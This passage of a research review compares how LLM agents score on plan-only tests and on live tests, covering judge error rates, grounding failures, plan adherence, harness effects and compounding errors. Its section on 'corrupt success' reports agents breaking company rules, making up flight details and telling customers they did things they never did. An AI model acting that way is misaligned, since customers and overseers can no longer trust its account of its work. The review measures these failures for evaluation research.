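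- *M* is the plan-only score, meaning the average probability that the agent chooses the recorded action in a situation from the recordings.
- *η* is the average probability, in those same situations, that it chooses a different action that is also valid. Exact matching gives no credit for this.
- *C* measures how far the agent's live route departs from the recordings. For each situation and each step, divide the probability that the live agent is there by that situation's share of the recorded data. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

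The expression in brackets is therefore the chance of an invalid action in a recorded situation. Multiplying it by *C* gives an upper limit on the chance of an invalid action at any one live step, and multiplying by *H* adds up these limits over the whole task. Subtracting the total from 1 gives the minimum chance of success. The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action, and that the live agent only reaches situations that occur in the recordings.

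Suppose *H* is 10 and *C* is 1. An agent with *M* = 70% and *η* = 28% takes an invalid action 2% of the time, so it is guaranteed to complete at least 80% of tasks. An agent with *M* = 90% and *η* = 8% has the same guarantee, although its plan-only score is 20 points higher. An exact-match test measures *M* but not *η*, so it cannot distinguish a careless agent from one that takes other correct routes. Yang and colleagues conclude that *M* can predict *J* across a group of agents if *C* stays within limits and *η* is small or similar for all of them.

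The bound is very loose as a forecast. With *C* = 1 and *H* = 10, an invalid-action rate of 10% already reduces the guarantee to zero, and assuming *C* = 1 is too generous. If every recording takes ten steps and no situation occurs twice, opening situations make up a tenth of the data, but every live run starts in one. *C* would therefore be 10 even for an agent that visited the same situations as the recorded people, just as often. With a 2% rate of invalid actions, the formula then gives 1 − 10 × 10 × 0.02 = −1, which guarantees nothing, even though ten steps with a 2% risk each can cause failure in at most 20% of runs.

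The bound is looser still because one situation that is rare in the recordings but common in live runs is enough to make *C* very large, and because the formula treats any invalid action as fatal, when a live agent may recover from it. If a website shows a pop-up that no recording contains, the second assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the live score, so a low plan-only score doesn't imply a low live score. It is most useful for explaining why step matching can mislead.

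### A plan-only test that did track live scores

A better-designed test can avoid some of these problems. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AgentNetBench from 100 recorded tasks on Windows and macOS. They added other acceptable actions by hand at each step, which moves much of *η* into the score. A click counts if it lands inside a box around the target. Typed text is scored by how many characters differ from the expected text. The agent also has to stop at exactly the right step.

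They compared step scores on this test with live success on OSWorld-Verified, a set of computer tasks in which each agent had at most 15 steps. They report a clear positive correlation. These five models have published scores on both:

| Model | AgentNetBench, steps correct (plan-only) | OSWorld-Verified, tasks completed (live, 15 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
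| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The models are in the same order in both columns except for OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B. Wang and colleagues say that the OpenCUA models score relatively high on AgentNetBench because their training data came from the same source as the benchmark and used the same kinds of action.

The plan-only scores predict agents' rank much better than their live success rate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got two thirds of steps right but completed fewer than one task in twenty. OpenAI CUA scored 6 points higher on steps and completed about six times as many tasks. The tasks also differ, since OSWorld-Verified runs on Ubuntu, so subtracting one column from the other would not measure how much performance drops when agents have to act.

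Wang and colleagues expected the scores to agree under a low step limit, because AgentNetBench measures only the agent's first choice at each step. With 15 steps, an agent has little time to recover from a bad choice. It has more time with 50 steps, and OpenCUA-32B's live score rose to 34.1% at that limit.

This agreement does not follow from the theorem. Even OpenCUA-32B missed 20.9% of steps, and with *H* = 15 and *C* = 1 the formula gives roughly −2.1, which is an empty worst-case guarantee. Scores can still correlate across a handful of fairly similar models. That correlation is useful for choosing between versions of a model during development, but it may not hold for models that make different kinds of mistakes.

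### Judges that never try the plan

An LLM judge can accept a plan nobody recorded, which avoids the main fault of exact matching. But a judge that only reads the plan may score it too high, because it can't check whether the seat is free or the exchange is allowed. Human readers in the household study had the same weakness and approved plans with missing steps, which they filled in for themselves.

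The clearest error rates for LLM judges come from interactive agents, so they bear on written plans only indirectly. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human verdicts on 144 failures and 114 passes. An offline LLM judge correctly identified 73 of the passes (64%) but only 12 of the failures (8%). It did not mark all the other failures as passes, because in about half of all cases it answered that the evidence was insufficient. It gave a verdict in 56% of all cases and agreed with the human verdict in 33% of all cases, so roughly two in five of its verdicts were wrong.

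An offline judge that was itself an agent found more of the failures (32%) but fewer of the passes (51%). *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* proposes a judge that creates situations to test each criterion and watches how the agent responds. It identified 82% of the passes and 60% of the failures, and reached a verdict in 92% of cases. Much of the improvement probably comes from having something to observe, and a judge that reads a plan has even less evidence than one that reads the record of a run.

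A tester can reduce the problem by giving the judge the starting state and the full list of preconditions. The judge then has to work through the plan one state at a time, as a validator does. It can make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the plan, so the validator is safer when a formal model exists.

### Passing the final check by breaking the rules

Live scores can be too high as well. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined this on τ-bench, where agents handle airline and shop requests from simulated customers. The benchmark bases success mainly on results such as the final state of the database. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read the full record of each run, along with the company's policy and the expected solution. They then counted a success only if the agent had also:

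- followed the company's rules
- described those rules correctly
- reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- done what it told the customer it had done
- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered the customer's questions

They use "corrupt success" for a run that passes the benchmark but breaks any of these conditions. Between 27% and 78% of passing runs were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of request.

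| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop, benchmark score | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Shop, without corrupt successes | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, benchmark score | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, without corrupt successes | 44% | 30% | 9% |

On shop requests, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking by 7 points under the benchmark's rule but loses by 11 under the stricter one. Mistral-Large-3 often got refund amounts wrong or made up flight details. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action the customer had agreed to, then never carried it out. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of shop tasks, but on only 24% when corrupt successes don't count.

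The size of the drop depends on a strict definition of a violation, which counts misstating a rule as much as making a forbidden refund. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. The judge's positive findings seem fairly reliable. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94–95% of them for each model. Some false alarms came from wording, such as "forfeited" in place of "non-refundable".

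However, that check covers only the runs the judge marked, so it cannot show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs. If it was more lenient with those, part of its lead over the other two models comes from that leniency, and the check would not detect it.

A fair comparison between plan-only and live scores depends on both tests enforcing the same rules. If a validator rejects any plan that skips the fee agreement but the live test checks only the final booking, the live score is inflated and the drop in score from planning to acting looks too small. If neither test checks the fee agreement, both scores are too high, but the difference between them may be about right.

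Final-state checks also reject some good runs. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks whose definitions left out legitimate solutions, so a run that met a written criterion failed the database check.

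## Turning a plan step into a valid action

Even under fair scoring, each step takes more work in a live test. When writing a plan, an agent can just put "hold a seat on the 16:20." To carry out that step, it has to find the flight in the booking system, send a command the system accepts, and work out whether the seat is now on hold.

### From words to effect

Suppose a first search showed one seat left on the 13:40 flight and several on the 16:20, but someone has since taken the seat on the 13:40. The booking system gives each flight a number. Carrying out the step involves five operations, each with its own typical error.

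| Operation | Done correctly | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the current state | The agent searches again and sees that the 13:40 is full | Stale state: it relies on the first search and goes for the 13:40 |
| Choose the object | It identifies the 16:20 as flight 50418 | Wrong object: it picks 50417, which is the 13:40, or makes up a number |
| Form the action | It sends `hold_seat(flight=50418, booking="QX7L2M")` | Invalid action: it leaves out the booking, or writes "16:20" where the system expects a number |
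| Check the effect | It looks up the booking and finds a held seat | False success: it takes the reply "request received" as proof |
| Update its beliefs | It notes that the hold lasts 15 minutes | Outdated belief: it waits 20 minutes for the customer's answer, then acts as if it still had the seat |

Grounding means turning a described step into a concrete action on an object that exists. It includes both choosing the object and forming the action. The booking system would reject an invented flight number, but it would accept the wrong flight's number if that flight had a free seat. Counting rejected commands therefore misses some of the worst grounding errors. An action can also be impossible even when it is well formed and uses the right object, like the exchange after check-in.

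Reading and checking cost extra calls, and agents often skip them, as they did in the October 2026 study of planning problems.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) describes a run on the real Six Flags website that shows several of these errors together. The agent, gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, had to find deals at the Great Escape park. It planned to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. During the second step, it ran a Google search and clicked a link to deals at Six Flags Great Adventure, a different park. The harness reported success because the click had worked.

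The agent then went to a page for the company's national sites and tried to pick "Great Escape Park" from a menu, which failed. It opened the menu and tried twice more, and failed both times. It never found any deals. Someone reading the plan would have had little reason to reject it.

### Live websites, with a good plan to follow

Aghzal and colleagues also measured how often agents fail for reasons other than the plan. They used 104 tasks on live websites from the *WebCanvas* test set. The content of the plans came from the set's human-marked milestones, which gpt-5-nano turned into readable text. The researchers then corrected the wording by hand.

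The agent received the plan and worked through it one step at a time, reading each page as text. After its attempts at a step, a checker decided whether it had achieved that step. A final judge then decided whether the whole task was complete. With these plans, gpt-5-nano succeeded on 36.4% of tasks, claude-haiku-4.5 on 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 on 17.3%. (Neither of the first two figures matches a whole number of tasks out of 104, so a few tasks may have dropped out.)

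The human plans worked better than the plans gpt-5-nano wrote in ordinary English, but only slightly better than those it wrote in a formal notation based on PDDL. Most of the failed runs would therefore have failed even with better plans. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck, although letting the agent revise its plan once after a failed attempt also raised its success rate.

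"Execution" here includes some small-scale planning, because the human plans averaged about three steps and took about seven actions to carry out. A step such as "go to the ticket store section" leaves the agent to decide how to get there. So grounding errors can't account for all of gpt-5-nano's failures, which made up 63.6% of tasks.

SeeAct, a 2024 web agent, gives a better idea of how much grounding errors alone can lower success. When people located the page elements for it, its success rate on live websites rose by about 13 points, but nearly half of the tasks still failed.

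The judging is another weakness, because gpt-5-nano was both the checker and the final judge for all three models, including itself. Aghzal and colleagues reviewed samples of its decisions and agreed with 41 of 50 verdicts on single steps and 43 of 50 on whole tasks. If 14% of the final verdicts on gpt-5-nano's runs were wrong, all in the same direction, its real success rate could be as low as 22% or as high as 50%. Even 50% would be poor for an agent with a good plan. The ranking of the models is less certain, because the judge may have graded its own runs more leniently.

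All three are small, cheap models from 2025, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would carry out the same plans.

### Fewer invalid actions, but not always better ones

How often an agent proposes an invalid action depends heavily on how the harness lets it express one. Aghzal and colleagues tried three formats with gpt-5-nano:

| Format | What the model does | Invalid share of proposed actions |
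| --- | --- | --- |
| Full action | Writes out the type of action and the page element | 34% |
| Numbered list | Picks from a list of the valid actions on the current page | 2% |
| Expanded set | Uses broader commands, such as searching Google, opening a web address or filling in a form | 3% |

Changing the format alone removed more than 90% of the invalid actions, but much of the uncertainty behind them remained. When the model was uncertain, it tended to name an element that didn't exist with the full format and to choose arbitrarily with the numbered list. With the expanded set, it often resorted to a Google search or guessed an address.

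These fallbacks are valid actions, so they don't appear in the invalid-action rate. Some of them do appear in other measures, each of which has its own denominator:

| Problem | Share of | gpt-5-nano | claude-haiku-4.5 | gemini-flash-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The action changed nothing on the page | All actions | 34.2% | 23.6% | 41.2% |
| The agent was outside the required website | All actions (page states for claude-haiku-4.5) | 16.7% | 16.9% | 14.7% |
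| The address led to a page with no information | Attempts to open an address directly | 32.0% | 25.3% | 31.2% |
| The agent repeated one action more than three times | Failures | 10.4% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

The rates can't be added because they have different denominators and one action can count in several rows. The 32.0%, for example, is a share of the addresses that gpt-5-nano opened directly, which means far fewer than 32% of all its actions led to an empty page.

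The 34.2% probably overstates the mistakes a little, because the expanded set included commands for saving information and for giving the final answer, neither of which should change a web page. Wasted actions don't predict success on their own, since claude-haiku-4.5 had fewer of them than gpt-5-nano but completed fewer tasks.

Other errors look like progress because the action is valid and changes the page. In one run, the agent had to filter results by the "Safety" department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. In others, it entered a ZIP code and assumed that the search had worked. Finding such errors requires checking whether the step achieved its purpose, such as whether the results now come from one department.

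Aghzal and colleagues suggest giving agents a way to report uncertainty, for instance by asking a question or requesting a new plan, so they don't have to click on something at every turn. An agent unsure which of two bookings the customer meant could then ask. A test would have to give credit for that question, or at least not count it as a wasted step.

### When agents leave their own plans

Agents can also fail by skipping steps in their plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026) measured this with three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan, which the harness added to its prompt, and then acted in an ordinary ReAct loop that did not force it to follow the plan.

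A program then matched the planned steps to the actions. A run kept its plan's structure only if every step the program could score appeared in the declared order. Extra actions between steps were allowed, but a single skipped step counted as a failure. The table gives the share of runs that kept the structure. The last two columns show the range across the three models for plans of different lengths.

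| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% |
| Mind2Web (recorded websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% |
| WebArena (replica websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% |

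The overall figures run from 12.1% to 67.9%. The abstract's range of 22–45% leaves out WebArena and doesn't fit Gemma-4-26B's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The researchers attribute the high WebArena figures to short plans, but plans there averaged 5.1 to 6.7 steps, slightly longer than on SWE-bench. WebArena also has the highest figures among plans of similar length, so something else about its tasks or how the program matches steps there must be involved.

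The rule itself causes some decline with length, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. On ALFWorld, the decline is too steep for that to be the only reason. Gemma-4-26B kept 49.6% of its plans of four or five steps but 4.8% of its plans of six or seven. If its chance of keeping each step had stayed the same, it would have kept roughly 30% or more of the longer plans. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks, or the agent may have run out of actions before it reached the last steps.

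These percentages are rough, because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. When two people and the program each assessed 100 ALFWorld runs, the two people agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The program's kappa with each person was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

### What enforcing the plan adds

The same study replaced the ordinary loop with software that controlled the order of work. The headline result is a rise in ALFWorld success from 48% to 92%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Enforcing the plan explains only a small part of it, as the results for all the methods show:

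| Method on ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Predefined: fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Sequential: plan revised as results come in | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Hierarchical: subgoals handed to separate workers | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
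| Search: several plans tried, best run kept | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |

The cleanest measure of enforcement is the difference in score between an unenforced plan and a fixed plan that the software enforces. The difference is 7.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1 point for Qwen3.6-35B and 36 points for Gemma-4-26B. Gemma barely functioned in the ordinary loop, so it may have benefited from any structure. For the other two models, most of the improvement came from revising plans, dividing up the work or trying several plans.

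This makes sense in ALFWorld, where the agent often has to search a house for an object. An agent that writes its plan beforehand can only guess which cupboard a mug is in, and if it sticks to a wrong guess, it won't find the mug.

The 92% comes from the Search method, which runs several plans separately and has a judge choose the best run. Whether an agent keeps one plan's steps in order isn't a meaningful measure for Search, because its plans are alternatives. Because Search also gets several attempts at each task, the researchers gave the ordinary loop three attempts and the same judge. Search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, depending on the model, so extra attempts don't explain the whole gain.

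Gemma-4-26B also graded the plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's unenforced plans averaged 2.84, and 48% of runs with them succeeded. Its Search plans averaged 2.53, but over 90% of runs with them succeeded. On individual tasks, a plan's grade had almost no correlation with success (between −0.18 and 0.18). A plan-only test using this judge would have been nearly useless for predicting live success on ALFWorld.

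### Following a plan without gaining from it

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, found that agents can follow a plan's priorities almost perfectly and gain little. They picked moments in customer-service and office tasks when an agent could look up two useful things in either order, then wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which lookup came first. In one hotel task, the plans differed by a single word, which told the agent to check either ratings or prices.

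On shop requests, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna looked up record A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, and in 0.3% when the plan put B first. Without a plan, it looked up A first in 84.9% of runs. The plan strongly influenced the agent's choice, but the A-first plan mostly matched what the agent would have done anyway. Comparing only that plan with no plan shows a 6-point difference, which might lead someone to conclude that the agent ignored its plan. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap.

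That default can depend on the order of a list. In a separate set of tasks, when the plan named no priority, reversing the list of orders or reservations cut the choice of A by 63 to 98 percentage points across three models. GPT-5.6 Luna went from choosing A in 96.7% of shop runs to never choosing it, although the records were the same. When the plan named a priority, list order made almost no difference. A vague plan step can therefore let the page layout determine which record the agent picks, and the agent may appear to know which record matters when it is only taking the first one.

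Li and colleagues then let agents finish 40 tasks under three conditions: an A-first plan, a B-first plan and no plan. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash each ran every task three times per condition, for 1,080 runs in total. The first column below shows how much switching the plan changed the chance of choosing A first.

| Tasks and model | Effect of switching the plan on the first choice | Success, no plan | Success, A-first plan | Success, B-first plan |
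| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop, GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 points | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.9 points | 61.5% | 66.7% | 59.0% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 points | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Office and travel apps, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.3 points | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

On shop and airline requests, adding a plan changed success by between −6.7 and +5.1 points, and every 95% interval included or touched zero. The intervals are wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss. The largest change, a drop of 19.4 points, came from only 12 office and travel tasks. On airline requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash used roughly 50% more tokens with either plan, without a clear benefit.

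The small effect on success is partly due to the design. Li and colleagues chose lookups that were useful in either order, so the order was unlikely to decide the outcome. Their result shows that following a plan doesn't guarantee a benefit, but not what would happen if the plan supplied something the agent lacked, such as the need to cancel a check-in before an exchange.

The two studies' different findings on whether agents follow plans are compatible because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues looked at one early choice that the plan spelled out, while the ALFWorld result depends on every step of a longer plan appearing in order. An agent can therefore follow a clear instruction about its next lookup and still skip a later step.

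Neither study gives much reason to treat following the plan as a goal in itself. If the plan is to hold the 13:40 flight and that flight is full, a good agent departs from the plan and offers the 16:20. But the order of some steps is itself a rule. An agent is wrong to exchange the ticket before the customer agrees to the €60 fee, even if she would have agreed. A test should enforce such rules. Other departures from the plan are useful for diagnosis but shouldn't lower the score by themselves.

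### What the harness lets an agent remember

The last of the five operations, updating beliefs, depends on what the harness carries over from one action to the next. ARC-AGI-3, a live test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions, shows how much this can matter. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal of each game by acting. It scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than a human baseline.

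Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another in November 2026. The test's organisers list the 100% in ARC Prize's *Results*, dated 17 November. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier model in the same series, explains how the harnesses differ. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

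The results for the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, give more detail:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
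| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |

With the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points to the model's score. With the adapter, it added almost nothing, and the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This is probably because the standard harness makes the model work out the same things repeatedly, which it does better when it can think for longer. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level in the table, which fits this explanation.

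The harness can also change which model ranks first. On the standard harness, Faisal reports Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, 81.2% to 70.3%. In ARC Prize's list, GPT-6.2 leads 100% to 97.72%. Claude's 97.72% presumably also comes from an adapted setup, since its score on the standard one is lower.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which setup should count. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable. A buyer wants to know what the model can do with good software around it,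 while a researcher comparing models wants the setups to differ as little as possible. One score can't serve both purposes here, because the two setups' scores are 30 points apart.

A harness can help with grounding as well as memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema. The model first decides which parts of the coloured grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it. With Schema, the model got a second attempt, at a higher reasoning setting, on any game where it first scored below 80, and the better score counted. A second attempt alone is unlikely to explain the 82-point gain.

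These results matter for comparisons between planning and acting. In a plan-only test, a model can reason and answer in a single response, so it loses no reasoning between steps. In a live test, a harness that discards reasoning makes the model start partly afresh after every action. This lowers the live score, and the drop can be mistaken for a weakness in acting. Lost reasoning probably does not explain the gap for GPT-4o in the October 2026 study, because that model does not produce long hidden reasoning. It could easily distort the comparison for a current reasoning model, so a tester should run the live version with reasoning preserved before attributing the difference to the model.

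## How errors build up over a long task

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks, because a single mistake may be enough. Sinha and colleagues begin with a simple formula for this. Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, whatever happened earlier. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps right with probability *p*ᵗ. To find the length *H* at which success falls to a chosen level *s*, set *p*ᴴ = *s* and take logarithms:

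*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy | Success after 20 steps | Success after 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 97% | 54% | 5% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it manage tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

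The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, independent of the others, and that the agent never repairs an error. These assumptions do not hold in general. Exchanging a ticket is harder than looking one up, and an agent that sends a malformed command often gets an error message and can try again. Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and their experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy.

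### What a 3% error rate does to a good plan

The formula can also account for repair. If the agent makes an error on a share *q* of steps and repairs each error with probability *r*, lasting errors occur on a share *q*(1 − *r*) of steps. The probability of success after *t* steps becomes (1 − *q*(1 − *r*))ᵗ.

A hypothetical agent writes a valid plan for 90% of tasks. Carrying out a plan takes 20 steps in the live environment, 3% of steps go wrong, and an invalid plan always fails.

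| | Calculation | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan-only test | | 90% |
| Live test, no repairs | 0.9 × 0.97²⁰ | 48.9% |
| Live test, half the errors repaired | 0.9 × 0.985²⁰ | 66.5% |

The live score is 41 points lower without repairs, although the agent plans equally well in both tests.

Accumulated errors lower the plan-only score much less because a written plan has fewer and coarser steps. If the plan has five steps and the agent gets each one right 97.9% of the time, 90% of its plans are valid. The error rate of about 2% per step is not much better than the 3% in the live test, but the agent has only five chances to go wrong. In the live test, one line of the plan, such as "hold a seat on the 16:20", takes several operations, and any of them can fail.

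Compounding errors can't fully explain every gap between planning and execution scores. In the October 2026 study of planning problems, the written plans had to list every action, so errors compounded in the plans too.

The formula also treats repairs as instant, but an error can go unnoticed for many steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, model this by treating a run as clean, contaminated or failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, about 60% survive.

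Repair rates may not improve along with accuracy. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at correcting unaided. In the invented example, an agent that cut its error rate from 3% to 1.5% but could no longer repair half of its errors would still score 66.5%.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

To test execution without planning, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and reported the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The model doesn't have to plan, because the word it receives determines the next step, and it needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

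The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs with no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop.

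Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. They slowly got worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

### Planting errors in the history

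Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This measure ignores mistakes carried over from earlier turns, so if the total is already off by 10 and the model adds the next number correctly, the turn counts as correct.

The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with all the earlier answers correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

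Using larger models fixed only the drop in accuracy caused by task length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the non-thinking Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planting errors in that history still lowered their accuracy. One possible reason is that language models learn to continue patterns in their context, including patterns of wrong answers.

Self-conditioning, in which one mistake makes the next more likely, can't explain why Qwen3-32B fell below 50% so early. That score counts a run as failed at its first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to condition on. The effect matters when an agent could still recover from a mistake.

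There is some evidence that agents with tools are more likely to make an error after an earlier one. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which 90.5% of GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Part of that drop probably comes from the task, since difficult edits are more likely to fail. They also cite repeated runs of Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, in which a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray from the usual route if the previous call had strayed. This comparison is better evidence because it held the model and task fixed.

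An experiment in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found an effect in the same direction for long written answers. Corrupting the earlier part of an answer harmed later correctness more than correcting that part helped.

### Thinking helps, with limits

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that removing their old reasoning from the history helped. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results.

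A running sum lets a model ignore its old answers, because it can recompute the total from the words and the dictionary. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested a case where ignoring them is harder. They gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two wrong solutions to it, and told the models to check those solutions before writing their own. These are the results on 13 fairly hard questions from a 2025 mathematics competition:

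| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

On ten questions from the 2024 competition, one wrong draft made almost no difference to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The smaller models' accuracy dropped sharply on most tests, and telling them that the draft was wrong did not restore it. When an agent tries to fix its own broken code, its task is more like working from a wrong draft than keeping a running sum. Thinking therefore reduces the problem, but some reasoning models may still be affected.

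Thinking also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in a single response. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list that they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one response |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six steps. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps. These are all 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Each figure also comes from a single uninterrupted response, so GPT-5's result doesn't show that it could take 2,176 actions in a live system.

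### The same step can get harder in a longer task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested the assumption that reasoning models are equally accurate at every step of a task. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. The 24-step version contained the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so a model with constant step accuracy should do equally well on those steps in both.

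Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version of the task, but in only 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long version. For gpt-oss-20b, putting 48 steps inside a 96-step task lowered the share of runs with all 48 right by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

Errors also became more frequent later in the run. If 72% of Qwen3-8B's long runs were still correct halfway, a constant error rate would leave at least 51% correct at the end. Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% were correct. A tester who measures step accuracy on a short task and raises it to a higher power could therefore badly overestimate success on a long one.

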